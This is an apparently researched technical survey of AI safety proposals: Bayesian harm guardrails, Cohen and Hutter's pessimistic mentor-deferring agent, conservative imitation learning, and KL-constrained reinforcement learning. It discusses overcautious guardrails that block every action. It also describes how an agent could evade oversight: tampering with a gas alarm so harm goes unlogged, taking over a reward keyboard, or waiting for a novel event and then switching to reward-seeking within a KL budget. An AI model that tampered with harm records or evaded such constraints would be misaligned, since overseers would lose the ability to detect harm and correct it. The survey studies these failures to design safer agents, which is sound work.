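The experiment compared four guardrails over 10,000 episodes, at several thresholds for the estimated probability of harm. One is given the true hidden list, to show what a guardrail could achieve with perfect knowledge. The others use the average over the posterior, the strong bound, and the rule from Proposition 3.3. That rule has no guarantee here because the agent's choices change as it learns, so the observations are not independent draws from one source.

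| Guardrail | Deaths | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| True hidden list | Near zero at low thresholds, high at a threshold of 0.1 | Generally higher than with the average |
| Average over the posterior | Zero at low thresholds, frequent at higher ones | Generally lower than with the true list |
| Strong bound, alpha near 1 | Frequent | Higher than with more caution, up to a point |
| Strong bound, middling alpha | Similar to the average, sometimes more | Similar to the average, sometimes less |
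| Strong bound, alpha near 0 | Few | Low |
| Rule from Proposition 3.3 | Few, as with a low alpha | Low, as with a low alpha |

Even perfect knowledge does not prevent deaths at a threshold of 0.1, because small risks add up. An arm with a mean of 2 passes the check, but pulling it 25 times has about a 35% chance of causing an explosion.

When alpha is above 0.5, the alpha set contains only the model with the most weight, because the second-ranked model cannot weigh more than the first and so makes up at most half of the running total. The guardrail then relies on a single best guess, and the agent often dies. Taking more risk increases the reward up to a point, but at a threshold of 0.1 and a high alpha, explosions end so many episodes early that the reward starts to fall.

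At the other extreme, the guardrail rejects almost everything, even at the higher thresholds. This can happen at the first step. The theorem gives a guarantee only if alpha is below the true list's prior weight, which is 1/1,024. An alpha that small initially puts all 1,024 lists in the alpha set. Under the most alarming list, which consists of ten 1s, an arm's mean reward is its number of features. At a threshold of 0.1, only an arm with two features or fewer can pass. In about 57% of episodes none of the ten arms qualifies, so the episode ends before the agent pulls any arm.

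The rule from Proposition 3.3 has the same problem. When all the weights are equal, the model that predicts the most harm has the largest product, so this rule also starts with the list of ten 1s. A guardrail based on the average would reject every arm at the first step in fewer than 1% of episodes.

Because the guardrail rejects every action at the start, the agent also can't learn that its most pessimistic hypotheses are wrong. A few pulls would show that the hidden list isn't all 1s, but the guardrail blocks them. Bengio and colleagues suggest that a mentor who demonstrates harmless behaviour could help with overcaution, because the agent would get data without taking the risk itself.

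On these results, a designer might reasonably prefer the average, which needs no alpha and performs about as well as the strong bound at its middling settings. But the experiment favours the average because the hidden list comes from the same distribution as the agent's prior. This makes the average correct in the long run, so about 5% of the pulls to which it gives a 5% risk will cause an explosion. The strong bound is for cases where the world is less typical than the prior suggests. About one hidden list in 18 has eight or more 1s, and for these lists the average will usually underestimate the danger of the arms at first. They have little effect on a result averaged over 10,000 episodes. An experiment that used only such lists would be a better test of whether the extra caution is worthwhile.

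### How often the estimates were too low

In a separate test, Bengio and colleagues switched off the explosions and the guardrail and had an agent choose arms uniformly at random for 10,000 episodes. They recorded how often the highest prediction in the alpha set was at least as high as the true probability of harm. The theorem guarantees a rate of at least 1 − alpha ÷ (prior weight of the true list), which here is 1 − 1,024 × alpha. The guaranteed rate is about 95% for an alpha of 0.00005 and 49% for 0.0005, and there is no guarantee from about 0.001 upwards.

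When alpha was large, the actual rate was well above the guaranteed minimum, but the high overall rate came from the less dangerous arms, where an underestimate would have mattered less. For arms with a true risk of 50%, the guardrail with a large alpha usually underestimated the risk. The overall rate therefore doesn't show that designers can safely use a larger alpha to reduce overcaution.

A likely explanation is that the agent initially expects every arm to be close to the average, which has a mean reward of 2.5. Until it has a lot of data, it underestimates unusually rewarding arms. The most dangerous arms therefore look safer than they are, and the safest look more dangerous. A small alpha corrects for this by including models in which the arm is exceptional. Tuning alpha for overall accuracy could produce a guardrail that misjudges lethal actions even though it is right about most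 actions.

### When the record of harm is wrong

In the bandit, the agent can always tell whether harm has occurred. In most real settings, it would depend on some record of harm, such as an alarm, a sensor reading or a human's report, and this record can be wrong. The 2024 version of the paper by Bengio and colleagues describes a record that is accurate except in some hard-to-reach states of the world. An agent that wants to get past the guardrail could try to reach one of those states, so that harm goes unrecorded.

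Suppose the chemical plant has a gas alarm, and the agent learns about harm from the alarm's log. Consider two world models that differ only in what the harm variable means. In the "occurred" model, it equals 1 when escaping gas hurts someone. In the "recorded" model, it equals 1 when the log shows that this has happened. As with the closed valve, no observation can distinguish the two models as long as the alarm works. If the occurred model starts with a weight of 0.002 and the recorded model with 0.02, the ratio will still be 1 to 10 after years of perfect records. Bengio and colleagues conclude that one should not expect the occurred model to outweigh the recorded model, even if nobody ever records harm incorrectly.

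The occurred model can be in the alpha set without having the most weight. While the records are correct, both models describe the data equally well, so the lower limit on the true model's weight applies to each of them. With an alpha of 0.0001, there is at least a 95% chance that the occurred model stays in the set for as long as the alarm works, along with the recorded model, which always has ten times as much weight.

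Now suppose the agent proposes to disconnect the alarm and release gas. The recorded model gives a probability of harm near zero, because nothing will appear in the log. The occurred model might give 90%. The guardrail uses the higher figure and rejects the plan. If only these two models had any weight, their weighted average would be about 8%, and a guardrail that used this average with a less cautious threshold would allow the plan.

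Bengio and colleagues add that tampering itself could count as a form of harm. The guardrail could then block the disconnection before the agent proposes releasing the gas, but only if someone has included tampering in the definition of harm.

The argument covers only the first time the record fails. Suppose that gas hurts someone while the alarm is disconnected, perhaps in an accident unrelated to the agent, and the log shows no harm. The recorded model gave that log entry a probability of nearly 1, and the occurred model gave it 0.1, so the occurred model's weight falls from 1/10 of the recorded model's weight to about 1/100. After four such accidents it is about 1/100,000, and the occurred model is no longer in the alpha set.

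Bayes' rule has worked correctly throughout. The theorem's guarantee applies to whichever model generates the agent's data, and once the log is wrong, the recorded model generates it. From then on, the bound limits only the probability that harm will appear in the log, so the gas can hurt people without the guardrail rejecting any action.

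## The pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent receives only observations and rewards. Nobody tells it what harm is, so it has no record of harm that could contain errors. It avoids disasters by avoiding anything that has never happened before. Unlike a guardrail, it chooses its own actions, but it lets a mentor choose when none of its options looks good enough.

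### Choosing the best worst case

At each step, the agent forms its beta set, the top-ranked world models that together hold more than a fraction beta of the posterior weight. For each policy, it calculates the value under every model in the set and keeps the lowest, which Cohen and Hutter call the pessimistic value. The agent's own choice is the policy with the highest pessimistic value.

Suppose the agent that runs the chemical plant has three world models left and is deciding whether to open the valve.

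| World model | Posterior weight | Value if the valve stays shut | Value if the valve opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening the valve raises production | 0.90 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| The same, but demand is about to fall | 0.08 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Opening the valve causes an explosion | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0 |

The weighted average value is 0.874 for opening the valve and 0.592 for leaving it shut. With a beta of 0.95, the agent still prefers to open it, because the two heaviest models cover 98% of the weight, and the worst case over those two is 0.8 with the valve open and 0.5 with it shut. With a beta of 0.99, the set of models also includes the explosion model, so the pessimistic value of opening the valve drops to 0 and the agent leaves it shut.

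The rule reverses one that Peter Sunehag and Marcus Hutter published in 2015. Their agent assumes the best case among a finite set of models, which encourages it to explore, whereas assuming the worst case discourages an agent from trying anything new. Cohen and Hutter cite experiments from 2003 in which Chris Gaskett found that unlimited pessimism, or planning for the worst possible outcome, did more harm than good. Beta limits the agent's pessimism so that it ignores disasters that only very implausible models predict.

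A later forum post, *Safety cases for Pessimism*, describes the worst case as an adversary's choice. The adversary may pick any world model that fits the past data almost as well as the best one, and it picks one in which the agent gets little reward. Cohen and Hutter's pseudocode gives the adversary slightly more freedom than their definition does, because it takes the minimum again at every planned step, so the adversary can switch models partway through a plan.

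### When the agent defers

The agent also keeps a posterior over mentor models, which are hypotheses about how the mentor chooses actions. It updates these weights only on steps where the mentor acts. To decide whether to defer, it does the following:

1. Draw one world model and one mentor model at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior weight.
2. Calculate the value of letting that mentor model choose every action from now on in that world model.
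3. Draw a random positive number as noise, for example from a uniform distribution between 0 and 2.
4. Defer if the sampled mentor value is greater than the agent's own pessimistic value plus the noise.
5. Defer in any case if the agent's pessimistic value is 0.

If the pessimistic value is 0.5 and the sampled mentor value is 0.8, the agent defers when the noise is below 0.3, which happens 15% of the time. If the sampled mentor value is only 0.52, the agent defers 1% of the time.

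Drawing hypotheses from the posterior in this way is called Thompson sampling, after William Thompson, who proposed it in 1933. The agent draws a pair of models with a joint weight of 1% about once in a hundred steps, so it sometimes asks for help even when it thinks the mentor probably has nothing to teach it.

The rule about a pessimistic value of 0 matters most at the start. A very pessimistic agent begins with so many models in its set that, for any action, at least one of them predicts no further reward, so the agent has to defer. As the mentor acts, the observations count against models that predicted ruin from ordinary actions, and the agent gradually starts to act for itself. In the forum post introducing the agent, Cohen notes that a more pessimistic agent needs more observations before this happens.

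The operators must also keep every reward at or above some small positive amount. The agent's predictions about its own behaviour eventually become accurate, so this minimum ensures that its pessimistic value will be 0 only finitely often. According to Cohen, breaking this rule would invalidate the performance results but not the safety result.

### Why the agent ends up at least as good as its mentor

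Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's pessimistic policy is at least as high as that of the mentor's policy in the long run, and the probability of a query goes to zero. Both results need a second realisability assumption, that the mentor's real policy is among the mentor models with a prior weight above zero.

The comparison with the mentor starts from whatever situation the agent is in, so an agent in a trap could still do as well as the mentor, who would do no better from there. The standard of success that counts a wrecked agent as optimal has the same problem. Protection against traps therefore has to come from the safety theorem.

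The probability that the agent queries its mentor goes to zero, but this doesn't guarantee that the queries ever stop. If the agent deferred with probability 1/t at step t, it would query about 14 times on average in its first million steps, and the expected total would keep growing without limit. Rohin Shah goes further than this result in his Alignment Newsletter summary, posted under Cohen's announcement, where he describes the agent as querying its mentor finitely many times. Neither result specifies how long the agent takes to become competent, although Ebtekar and Cohen later proved rates for their own agent.

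Both results follow from a theorem that Cohen and Hutter call "Exploiting Surpasses Exploring". For any pair of a world model and a mentor model whose posterior weights stay away from zero, the pessimistic policy actually earns, in the long run, at least as much reward as the pair predicts for the mentor.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose that at infinitely many steps, some such pair predicts that the mentor would earn at least a fixed margin more than the pessimistic policy really would.

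The agent keeps following its pessimistic policy with some minimum probability. The models in the beta set therefore come to predict that policy's results correctly, by an extension of the Merging of Top Opinions lemma. The pessimistic value ends up close to the policy's true value, so the pair's prediction for the mentor also exceeds the pessimistic value.

Because the pair keeps its weight, the agent continues to draw it with some minimum probability, and the noise is sometimes smaller than the margin. When both happen, the agent defers to the mentor, so it keeps making queries. From each query, the agent learns what the mentor does and what happens next. Eventually, the models in the beta set correctly predict the result of following the mentor model for one step and the pessimistic policy after that.

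This mixed plan cannot have a higher pessimistic value than the pessimistic policy, which has the highest. So the gain that the pair predicts must come mostly from rewards more than one step ahead. With some minimum probability, the pair still predicts a gain after that step, and the agent sometimes defers there too. By the same argument, the gain must come from more than two steps ahead, then more than three, and so on.

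Discounting makes this impossible. If each step counts for 90% as much as the one before, all the rewards from 34 steps ahead onwards together contribute less than 0.03 to the value, so the pair cannot keep predicting a gain of 0.03.

The true world model and the mentor's real policy form a pair of this kind, because their posterior weights almost surely stay above some positive level. The pessimistic policy therefore eventually matches the real mentor. Queries become rare because a finite number of lasting pairs ends up with nearly all the weight, and the advantage each predicts for the mentor falls to zero or towards it. The noise is always positive, so it is increasingly unlikely to be smaller than that advantage.

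### The rival model that predicts ruin

The safety result, which Cohen and Hutter call the "Probably Respecting Precedent" theorem, is about events. An event E is a rule that takes the history, up to and including the latest action, and answers yes or no. "The agent has just opened the valve" is an example. The theorem gives a lower limit on the probability that, over its whole lifetime, the agent never makes E happen for the first time by its own action:

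probability ≥ 1 − (1 − beta) ÷ (c_E × w(mu))

Here mu is the true world model, w(mu) is its prior weight, and c_E is a positive number that depends on the event E. The mentor may still cause E.

The proof constructs an alternative model, mu_E, that makes exactly the same predictions as the true model mu until E happens, and from then on predicts a reward of 0 at every step forever. In the chemical plant example, mu_E describes the real plant, except that opening the valve ends all reward. This model exists even if nobody has thought of explosions or corroded pipes.

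The rival must be in the agent's model class. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by letting the class contain every world model that a program can run within given time and memory limits. A program for mu_E runs mu, checks after every action whether E has happened, and switches to zero reward if it has. The check must be fast enough to keep the whole program within the limits. For instance, if the class allows a running time proportional to t³ for the first t steps, the check at step t can take time proportional to t².

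The number c_E is the rival's prior weight divided by the true model's. As long as E has not happened, both models give the same probability to everything the agent observes, so the ratio between their weights never changes. At every step before E,

posterior weight of mu_E = c_E × posterior weight of mu

Because the true model's weight has a floor, the rival's weight stays at or above c_E × delta × w(mu) until E happens, with probability at least 1 − delta. The beta set contains any model whose weight is above 1 − beta. If the designer sets 1 − beta equal to c_E × delta × w(mu), the rival will probably stay in the set until E happens. Solving for delta gives the theorem's failure probability, delta = (1 − beta) ÷ (c_E × w(mu)).

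With the rival in the set, any policy whose next action would trigger E has a pessimistic value of 0, since the rival predicts no reward from that action onwards and rewards are never negative. The agent prefers any policy with a pessimistic value above 0, and defers to the mentor if there is none. Either way, the agent's own action does not make E happen for the first time.

This argument uses neither the mentor models nor the random part of the query rule. An agent that deferred only when its pessimistic value was 0 would be just as safe, but it might never learn what its mentor knows.

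### How pessimistic the agent has to be

Suppose the true model has a prior weight of 0.01, c_E is 0.001, and the designer accepts a 5% chance of failure. Then 1 − beta can be at most 0.05 × 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million. The guarantee disappears quickly as beta falls.

| Beta | Limit on the probability of failure |
|---|---|
| 0.9999999 | 1% |
| 0.9999995 | 5% |
| 0.999999 | 10% |
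| 0.99999 | No guarantee |
| 0.99 | No guarantee |

A c_E of 0.001 is also a generous assumption. Under a prior that halves a model's weight for each extra bit in its program, c_E is roughly 2^−n, where n is the number of bits needed to state the event, so 0.001 corresponds to an event that takes about ten bits. An event that takes a hundred bits, about as much as a dozen letters of text, would require 1 − beta to be at most about 4 × 10^−34.

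Cohen and Hutter consider the factor w(mu) less of a problem than it looks, because an initial period of mentor-led actions could give the true environment much more weight. In the example, this could raise the permitted 1 − beta to at most about 5 in 100,000. This period cannot raise c_E, because no observation can change the ratio between mu_E and mu until E happens. Ebtekar and Cohen see the 2020 bound's dependence on the true environment's complexity as a weakness, and their own bound avoids it.

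The designer does not need to know in advance which events to guard against. The theorem is stated for one event at a time, but its proof covers many at once, because the guarantee can fail only if the true model's weight falls too far. In the 95% of runs where this does not happen, the agent respects precedent for every event with a c_E of at least 0.001. The 5% risk therefore applies to all such events together, even if there are a thousand of them.

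### Disasters that take time

The theorem covers only actions that make E happen immediately, so the wording of E matters a great deal. Suppose E is "the sensors have shown an explosion", and the agent opens the valve and the plant blows up. The sensors report the explosion before the next action, so every action the agent could now take makes E happen. The agent's pessimistic value is 0, so it defers to the mentor. Formally, the mentor then takes the action that first makes E happen, and the agent has not broken the guarantee.

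The agent would still have had a reason to leave the valve shut. The rival predicts no further reward once the sensors have shown an explosion, so with a discount factor of 0.9 per step, the pessimistic value of opening the valve is at most 0.1. But if the gas takes 40 steps to ignite, the lost rewards are only about 0.015, and the agent might accept that loss in return for higher production.

Cohen's forum post offers a way to cover delayed disasters. The event to prevent can be defined as "the agent has taken an action that will eventually cause E with at least a given probability", which happens as soon as the agent acts. The theorem applies to this event if the model class is large enough. Cohen's example of an event worth preventing, "Everyone is probably about to be dead", has this form.

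The difficulty is that predicting an explosion takes more computation than detecting a past one, because the program has to forecast the plant's future instead of reading a sensor log. The forecast may be too slow for a model class that easily includes the check for a past explosion. The designer doesn't have to define the disaster but does need an upper limit on the computation required to recognise it in advance. A larger model class covers more events but gives the agent more models to consider.

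Cohen and Hutter also prove a corollary about incentives that applies to delayed events. While mu_E is in the beta set, any rewards after E count as 0 in the pessimistic value, so the agent has no reason to bring about E as a means to more reward. This would matter for an agent that might otherwise have an incentive to seize control of its surroundings, but it does not rule out E as a side effect of a plan whose rewards come earlier.

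### Good and bad novelty

The construction of mu_E works equally well for harmful and beneficial events. If no mentor has ever cured a certain disease, the event "the agent has just given a treatment that cures it" is as unprecedented as an explosion. Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their own agent has the same limitation and cannot be the first to achieve an outcome that requires more skill than any mentor has.

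Even "this is step 1,000" defines an event. Any action at step 1,000 triggers it, so if the corresponding rival is in the beta set, the agent has to defer at that step, however routine the situation. This can happen only a limited number of times because the rivals' total weight is fixed. But with a beta of 0.9999995, nearly two million models could each have enough weight to guarantee their inclusion in the set.

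The mentor may have to open the valve many times before the agent will use it. After the mentor has opened it once, "the valve has just opened for the second time" is still a new event with its own rival.

Cohen and Hutter argue informally that such an agent can outperform its mentor. They reason that people often fail to notice patterns that, given what they have observed, are 99% likely to be real, and that an agent with a beta of 0.99 should be able to exploit them. But in the worked example, a beta of 0.99 gives no safety guarantee. With a beta high enough to give one, the agent could rely only on patterns that are almost certain, and people presumably miss fewer of those. Cohen admits in a forum post that the agent might never become much better than a human at a level of pessimism that is known to be safe.

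Shah compares pessimism with impact measures, which penalise an AI system for large effects on the world. Shah doubts that either method, without taking account of what people value, can rule out every catastrophe and still be useful enough to replace other kinds of AI. Shah also reads Cohen as conceding that a safe agent may end up always deferring. For any fixed beta below 1, the result about queries rules out deferring at every step forever, but the agent could still defer for longer than anyone is willing to wait.

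In the forum post that Shah was commenting on, Cohen also suggests that a much lower beta might be enough to prevent an important kind of disaster. Suppose an operator types the agent's rewards on a keyboard. The agent might have one model in which reward depends on how satisfied the operators are, and another in which it depends on which keys somebody presses. An ordinary agent that gives enough weight to the keyboard model might try to take over the keyboard. A pessimistic agent with both models in its beta set expects little reward from this plan, because the satisfaction model predicts that the operators would be unhappy.

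This is plausible as long as both models fit the data. But the satisfaction model has the same weakness as the "occurred" model in the gas alarm example. If the operator sometimes mistypes the reward, each mistake counts against the satisfaction model, which drops out of the set sooner when beta is lower. Cohen and Hutter present the argument as motivation and do not claim that it settles the matter.

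*Safety cases for Pessimism* suggests limiting pessimism to chosen questions, such as whether the agent is telling a lie, and letting the agent weigh other risks normally. The agent would then not have to guard against far-fetched possibilities, such as a world in which God hates people who take ferries on Tuesdays. This should make it more useful, but someone has to choose the questions, so the agent loses some protection against dangers nobody has thought of. The post also points out that an agent too pessimistic to act at least fails harmlessly.

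*How teams went about their research at AI Safety Camp* describes a project in which five people, with Cohen as research mentor, trained a pessimistic agent that could ask for help. They concluded that an agent can learn safely if it has a safe mentor and is pessimistic about unknown situations.

### How far the guarantee depends on the mentor

When the event is a catastrophe, the theorem is reassuring only if the mentor will not cause it. *Pessimistic Bayesianism for conservative optimization and imitation* (Cohen, 2023), an Oxford doctoral thesis, therefore describes the result as covering any novel event that a mentor would never cause.

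A corollary called "Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do" applies the theorem to the event "the latest action is one that the mentor had zero probability of taking". The mentor cannot cause this event, by definition, and a sufficiently pessimistic agent probably won't be the first to cause it, so it probably never happens. The corollary requires that a program in the relevant complexity class can work out which actions the mentor would never take. It also requires the mentor's probability of taking those actions to be exactly zero. If a human mentor has even a one-in-a-billion chance of pressing a given button, the corollary does not rule out the agent pressing it every day.

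Cohen and Hutter found a simple example in which the agent remains distinguishable from its mentor even as beta approaches 1. The agent can choose heads, which earns a reward of 1, or tails, which earns 1/2. The mentor chooses by flipping a fair coin, so the value of the mentor's policy is 3/4. For every beta, with probability 1, the agent chooses heads more than half the time in the long run.

The agent can't match the mentor by alternating between the two actions. In the long run, its value has to be at least about 0.75 at every step, including the steps where it chooses tails. With a discount factor of 0.9 per step, an alternating policy that is about to choose tails has a value of only 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9 ÷ 1.9, or about 0.737, because the smaller reward comes first. So the agent has to choose heads more than half the time.

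This is good behaviour, since heads gives more reward. But it means that raising beta does not make the agent imitate its mentor, and an outside observer can always tell them apart eventually. Suppose the observer is initially undecided between a fair coin and one with a slight bias towards heads, and let E be the event that the observer becomes 99% sure of the bias. If the mentor makes every choice, Ville's inequality limits the probability of E to about 1%, whereas under the pessimistic agent E happens with probability 1 if the bias is small enough.

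A program can easily check for E, so the precedent theorem applies, and with a high enough beta the agent is unlikely to trigger E. Since E is certain to happen, the mentor probably triggers it. The agent's earlier choices bring the observer close to 99%, and then the mentor flips heads during a query. Acting alone, the mentor would have had a 1% chance of causing E, but now the mentor is very likely to cause it.

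The same thing could happen with a dangerous event. A mentor who is safe in familiar situations may have to take over in a situation the agent has created, and the theorem does not limit what the mentor does there.

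## Imitating a demonstrator only where plausible models agree

The pessimistic agent can lead its mentor into a situation the mentor would never have reached alone. Cohen and colleagues designed their imitation learner to avoid this. The imitator succeeds if events unfold much as they would have with the demonstrator making every choice.

Imitation is difficult because small errors build up. A driver who copies someone else's steering almost perfectly may still drift towards the edge of the road, where the other driver never went and so never showed what to do. Cohen and colleagues cite a 2010 result by Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell in which, even for environments that restart, the upper limit on an imitator's mistakes grows with the square of the length of the run.

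### Acting on the lowest probability

At each step, the imitator does the following:

1. Form the alpha set of demonstrator models.
2. For each action, find the lowest probability that any model in the set gives it.
3. Take each action with that lowest probability.
4. With whatever probability is left over, query the demonstrator.

The imitator updates its posterior only after a query, since its own actions carry no information about the demonstrator.

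Suppose a human operator runs the chemical plant, and the alpha set contains two models of how the operator treats the valve.

| | Leave the valve shut | Open the valve | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| Model B | 0.6 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Lowest probability | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The imitator leaves the valve shut with probability 0.6, opens it with probability 0.1, and queries the operator with probability 0.3. If model A is correct, the operator opens the valve in 10% of those queries, so the valve opens with total probability 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.13, which is 1.3 times the operator's own probability. In general, as long as the true model is in the alpha set, the probability of any action is at most (1 + the query probability) times the demonstrator's probability of taking it.

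If the set also contained a model in which the operator never opens the valve, the lowest probability for opening it would be 0. Only the operator could then open it, and the imitator would query 40% of the time. Randomness alone doesn't cause queries. If the operator flips a fair coin in every model in the set, the imitator flips one too and never queries.

### What the five theorems guarantee

The theorems assume realisability, and w is the prior weight of the true demonstrator model. Most of the theorems involve the same large number:

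S = number of actions × (24/w + 12) ÷ alpha³

A good run, in the table below, is one in which the true model never leaves the alpha set.

| Theorem | Result |
|---|---|
| 1 | The cubes of the query probabilities, summed over all steps, have an expected total of at most S |
| 2 | A run is good with probability at least 1 − alpha/w |
| 3 | In good runs, the cubes of the gap between the imitator's own action probabilities and the demonstrator's have an expected total of at most S ÷ (1 − alpha/w) |
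| 4 | In good runs, the divergence from the demonstrator over t steps is at most S^(1/3) × t^(2/3) ÷ (1 − alpha/w)² − ln(1 − alpha/w) |
| 5 | If an event within t steps has probability q under the demonstrator, the probability that the imitator has a good run containing it is at most t²S ÷ (ln x − 3 ln ln(1 + x^(1/3)))³, where x = t²S ÷ 27q |

Theorems 3 and 4 also require alpha to be smaller than w.

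The divergence in Theorem 4 is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much evidence an observer would gather, on average, that the imitator is acting instead of the demonstrator. The limit on this divergence grows more slowly than t, so the evidence per step shrinks towards zero.

Theorems 4 and 5 also require what Cohen and colleagues call fairness, which means that neither the environment nor the demonstrator may react to who chose an action. A client who becomes angry on learning that a machine wrote an email would break this condition, as would an operator who gets careless because queries have become rare.

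A smaller alpha makes a good run more likely but also increases S, which weakens all the other results. Since alpha has to be well below w, S grows roughly with the fourth power of 1/w.

The cube of alpha comes from how the proof isolates individual models. The total squared error of a weighted average over the top few models is at most about 6/w. The proof recovers the error of, say, the fifth model by comparing the average over the top five with the average over the top four. If the fifth model makes up a fraction alpha of the total weight, this comparison can multiply the squared error by 1/alpha². The set can contain up to 1/alpha models, which supplies the third factor of 1/alpha. Theorem 1 has cubes instead of squares because the imitator sees the demonstrator's actions only when it queries, so each squared error is weighted by the query probability.

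### How loose the main result is

In Theorem 5, which they present as their main result, Cohen and colleagues prove that an event that would be very unlikely under the demonstrator stays unlikely under the imitator. Unlike earlier theory about imitation, the theorem doesn't assume a limit on how bad the event could be. The designer still has to add alpha/w to the bound on the event's probability to account for the runs that aren't good.

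The proof multiplies the factor from the valve example over all t steps. If queries are rare, most of the factors are close to 1. But Theorem 1 limits queries only on average, and the event might happen only in runs where the imitator queries far more than usual. The proof has to allow for this, which makes the bound extremely loose.

With two actions, w = 0.01 and alpha = 0.0005, S is about 39 trillion. No query probability can exceed 1, so Theorem 1 does not rule out a query at every step for the first 39 trillion steps. Over 1,000 steps, Theorem 5 limits an event's probability to 1% only if its probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−6,800,000).

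A much simpler argument gives a better bound here. The query probability is at most 1, so each step at most doubles an event's probability, and 1,000 steps multiply it by at most 2^1000. This gives the same 1% limit for any event whose probability under the demonstrator is below about 10^(−303). Theorem 5 gives the better bound only after about 10^16 steps.

The useful case in practice is an action that the demonstrator has no chance of taking. In a good run, the imitator never takes it either, because it uses the lowest probability. As with the pessimistic agent, this guarantee doesn't cover actions that a human might take by a rare slip.

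Cohen and colleagues aren't sure that their bounds are the best possible. In a comment on Cohen's 2021 forum post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano pointed out a limit to how far they can be improved. Suppose there are a thousand equally weighted models of a demonstrator who never acts at random, and each wrong model makes one wrong prediction, at a different step from the others. The imitator has to query at each of these steps because a plausible model disagrees, and each query eliminates only one model, so it needs 999 queries, or about 1/w. Cohen agreed that no bound of this general kind could be better than that, and that the proved bound was worse. With two actions and an alpha of 0.05 × w, S is about 4 × 10^17 in this case. Cohen also called the example preposterous as a description of the real world, where many wrong models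 would fail at the first observation.

### The travel agency experiment

Cohen and colleagues tested the imitator in a simulation small enough to track every model. The demonstrator works for a travel agency and chooses restaurants for three clients. Each recommendation has four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. For each client and feature, the demonstrator says yes with a probability of 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A model assigns one of these probabilities to each of the twelve client-feature pairs, so there are 3^12 = 531,441 possible models.

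A client quits if some other set of four probabilities explains the past recommendations more than 100 times as well as the set the client wants. Clients who always want a Michelin star quit the first time they don't get one. Clients hardly ever quit when the demonstrator makes all the recommendations.

Each run lasted 32,768 steps, with an alpha of 10^(−14). Over 20 runs with different random seeds, the imitator made 486.75 ± 52.63 queries, and no client quit. About three-eighths of the steps call for a recommendation, and on the others every model agrees that there is nothing to do. The imitator therefore queried for about 4% of the recommendations.

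This alpha makes the imitator cautious. After 1,000 steps, for example, the models in the alpha set assigned probabilities from 0.11 to 0.44 to one recommendation for the second client. The model with the most posterior weight assigned 0.22, but the imitator used 0.11, which came from models with less than a millionth of the posterior weight.

By Theorem 2, the chance of a bad run is about 5 in a billion if all the lists start with equal weight. Theorem 1 is uninformative here because S is about 2 × 10^50, while the sum that the theorem bounds cannot exceed 32,768. The number of queries is low because a few hundred examples are enough to tell the lists apart in this simulation. The experiment didn't include a less cautious imitator for comparison, so it doesn't show whether clients would have quit without the extra caution.

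### When an agent optimises on top of an imitation

Imitation alone may be fairly safe. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, examine and reject six arguments that an advanced system trained to imitate humans could cause human extinction. But a perfect imitator does only what its demonstrator would do. Developers who want more often start with an imitator and train it further to earn reward.

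Companies have built many language models this way, first training a base model to predict text written by people, then using reinforcement learning to make its answers score well. Lambert's *Lecture 10* explains that training on human feedback maximises the reward minus a penalty for drifting from a reference model. Training on tasks with checkable answers also limits this drift, but the best practices differ.

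The usual penalty is the KL divergence of the new policy from the base model. If the base model gives an action probability p and the new policy always takes it, the divergence is ln(1/p) nats. This is 2.3 nats for an action with a probability of 10%, 6.9 nats for a probability of 0.1%, and infinite for a probability of zero. So if the base model copied a trusted policy exactly, any finite limit on the divergence would rule out everything the trusted policy never does.

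In practice, the base model only predicts the trusted policy, and *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that this can remove the protection. The Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence published the final version in July 2025.

Suppose a human operator would never press a certain button, but the base model has too little data to be sure, so it gives a press a probability of one in a thousand. The base model is an excellent imitation by the usual standard, because it predicts almost everything the operator does. An agent that matches the base model and presses the button one time in a thousand has zero divergence from the base model but infinite divergence from the operator. An agent that is certain to press the button has a divergence of about 6.9 nats from the base model.

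### How a new situation lets the agent change its behaviour

The main theorem is about an ideal Bayesian imitator, which considers every demonstrator that a program could describe and gives shorter programs more weight. The proof adapts the rival models from the pessimistic agent's safety theorem. Each demonstrator model has a copy that behaves identically until some new event E happens, then pursues the agent's reward as well as it can.

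Rival models make the pessimistic agent careful, but in a Bayesian imitation the copies add probability to reward-seeking behaviour, and the agent can exploit this. If the copies need n extra bits of program, they still hold at least about 2^(−n) of the weight when E happens. An agent that switches to pure reward-seeking at that point diverges from the imitation by at most n bits, or about 0.69n nats, over the rest of its life. With 100 extra bits, the total is at most about 69 nats, whether the agent continues for ten steps or ten million. Most of the divergence comes at the start because the agent's own actions then count as evidence for the copies, which raises the probability the imitation assigns to further reward-seeking.

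The extra bits have to describe the event and the reward function, and both descriptions can be short. They also have to specify a number that determines when the program's search has found a good enough policy. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it is harder to understand how many bits this number needs, and the bound is weak if it needs many.

Before E happens, the agent can copy the base model without penalty, so it can wait for a suitable event. More training data hardly helps, because it covers only some of the simple events. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that increases without limit. For example, "this is step 10^100" is a very short description of an event that will not have occurred in training.

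All this matters only if earning close to the maximum reward would be harmful. Cohen and colleagues argue that it often would be, because a capable agent could get the most reward by taking control of how the reward is set.

Replacing the KL divergence with total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, makes things worse. An agent allowed to shift 1% of the probability can move it to whatever action earns the most reward, even if the base model copies the trusted policy perfectly and gives that action zero probability.

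### The teacher that stopped talking

To test for this effect, Cohen and colleagues trained an agent to play a teacher in a written conversation. Mixtral, an open language model, supplied the student's lines and served as the base model for the teacher. After each student reply, a separate program rated how positive the reply was, and the agent received a reward between 0 and 1 based on that rating. An episode lasted 256 tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

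A fixed penalty per token was hard to tune. Either the agent learned nothing, or it found a rewarding strategy and the penalty became too small to matter. The researchers therefore gave the agent a total budget of 10 or 20 nats for each episode. They trained three agents with the larger budget and four with the smaller one, then discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

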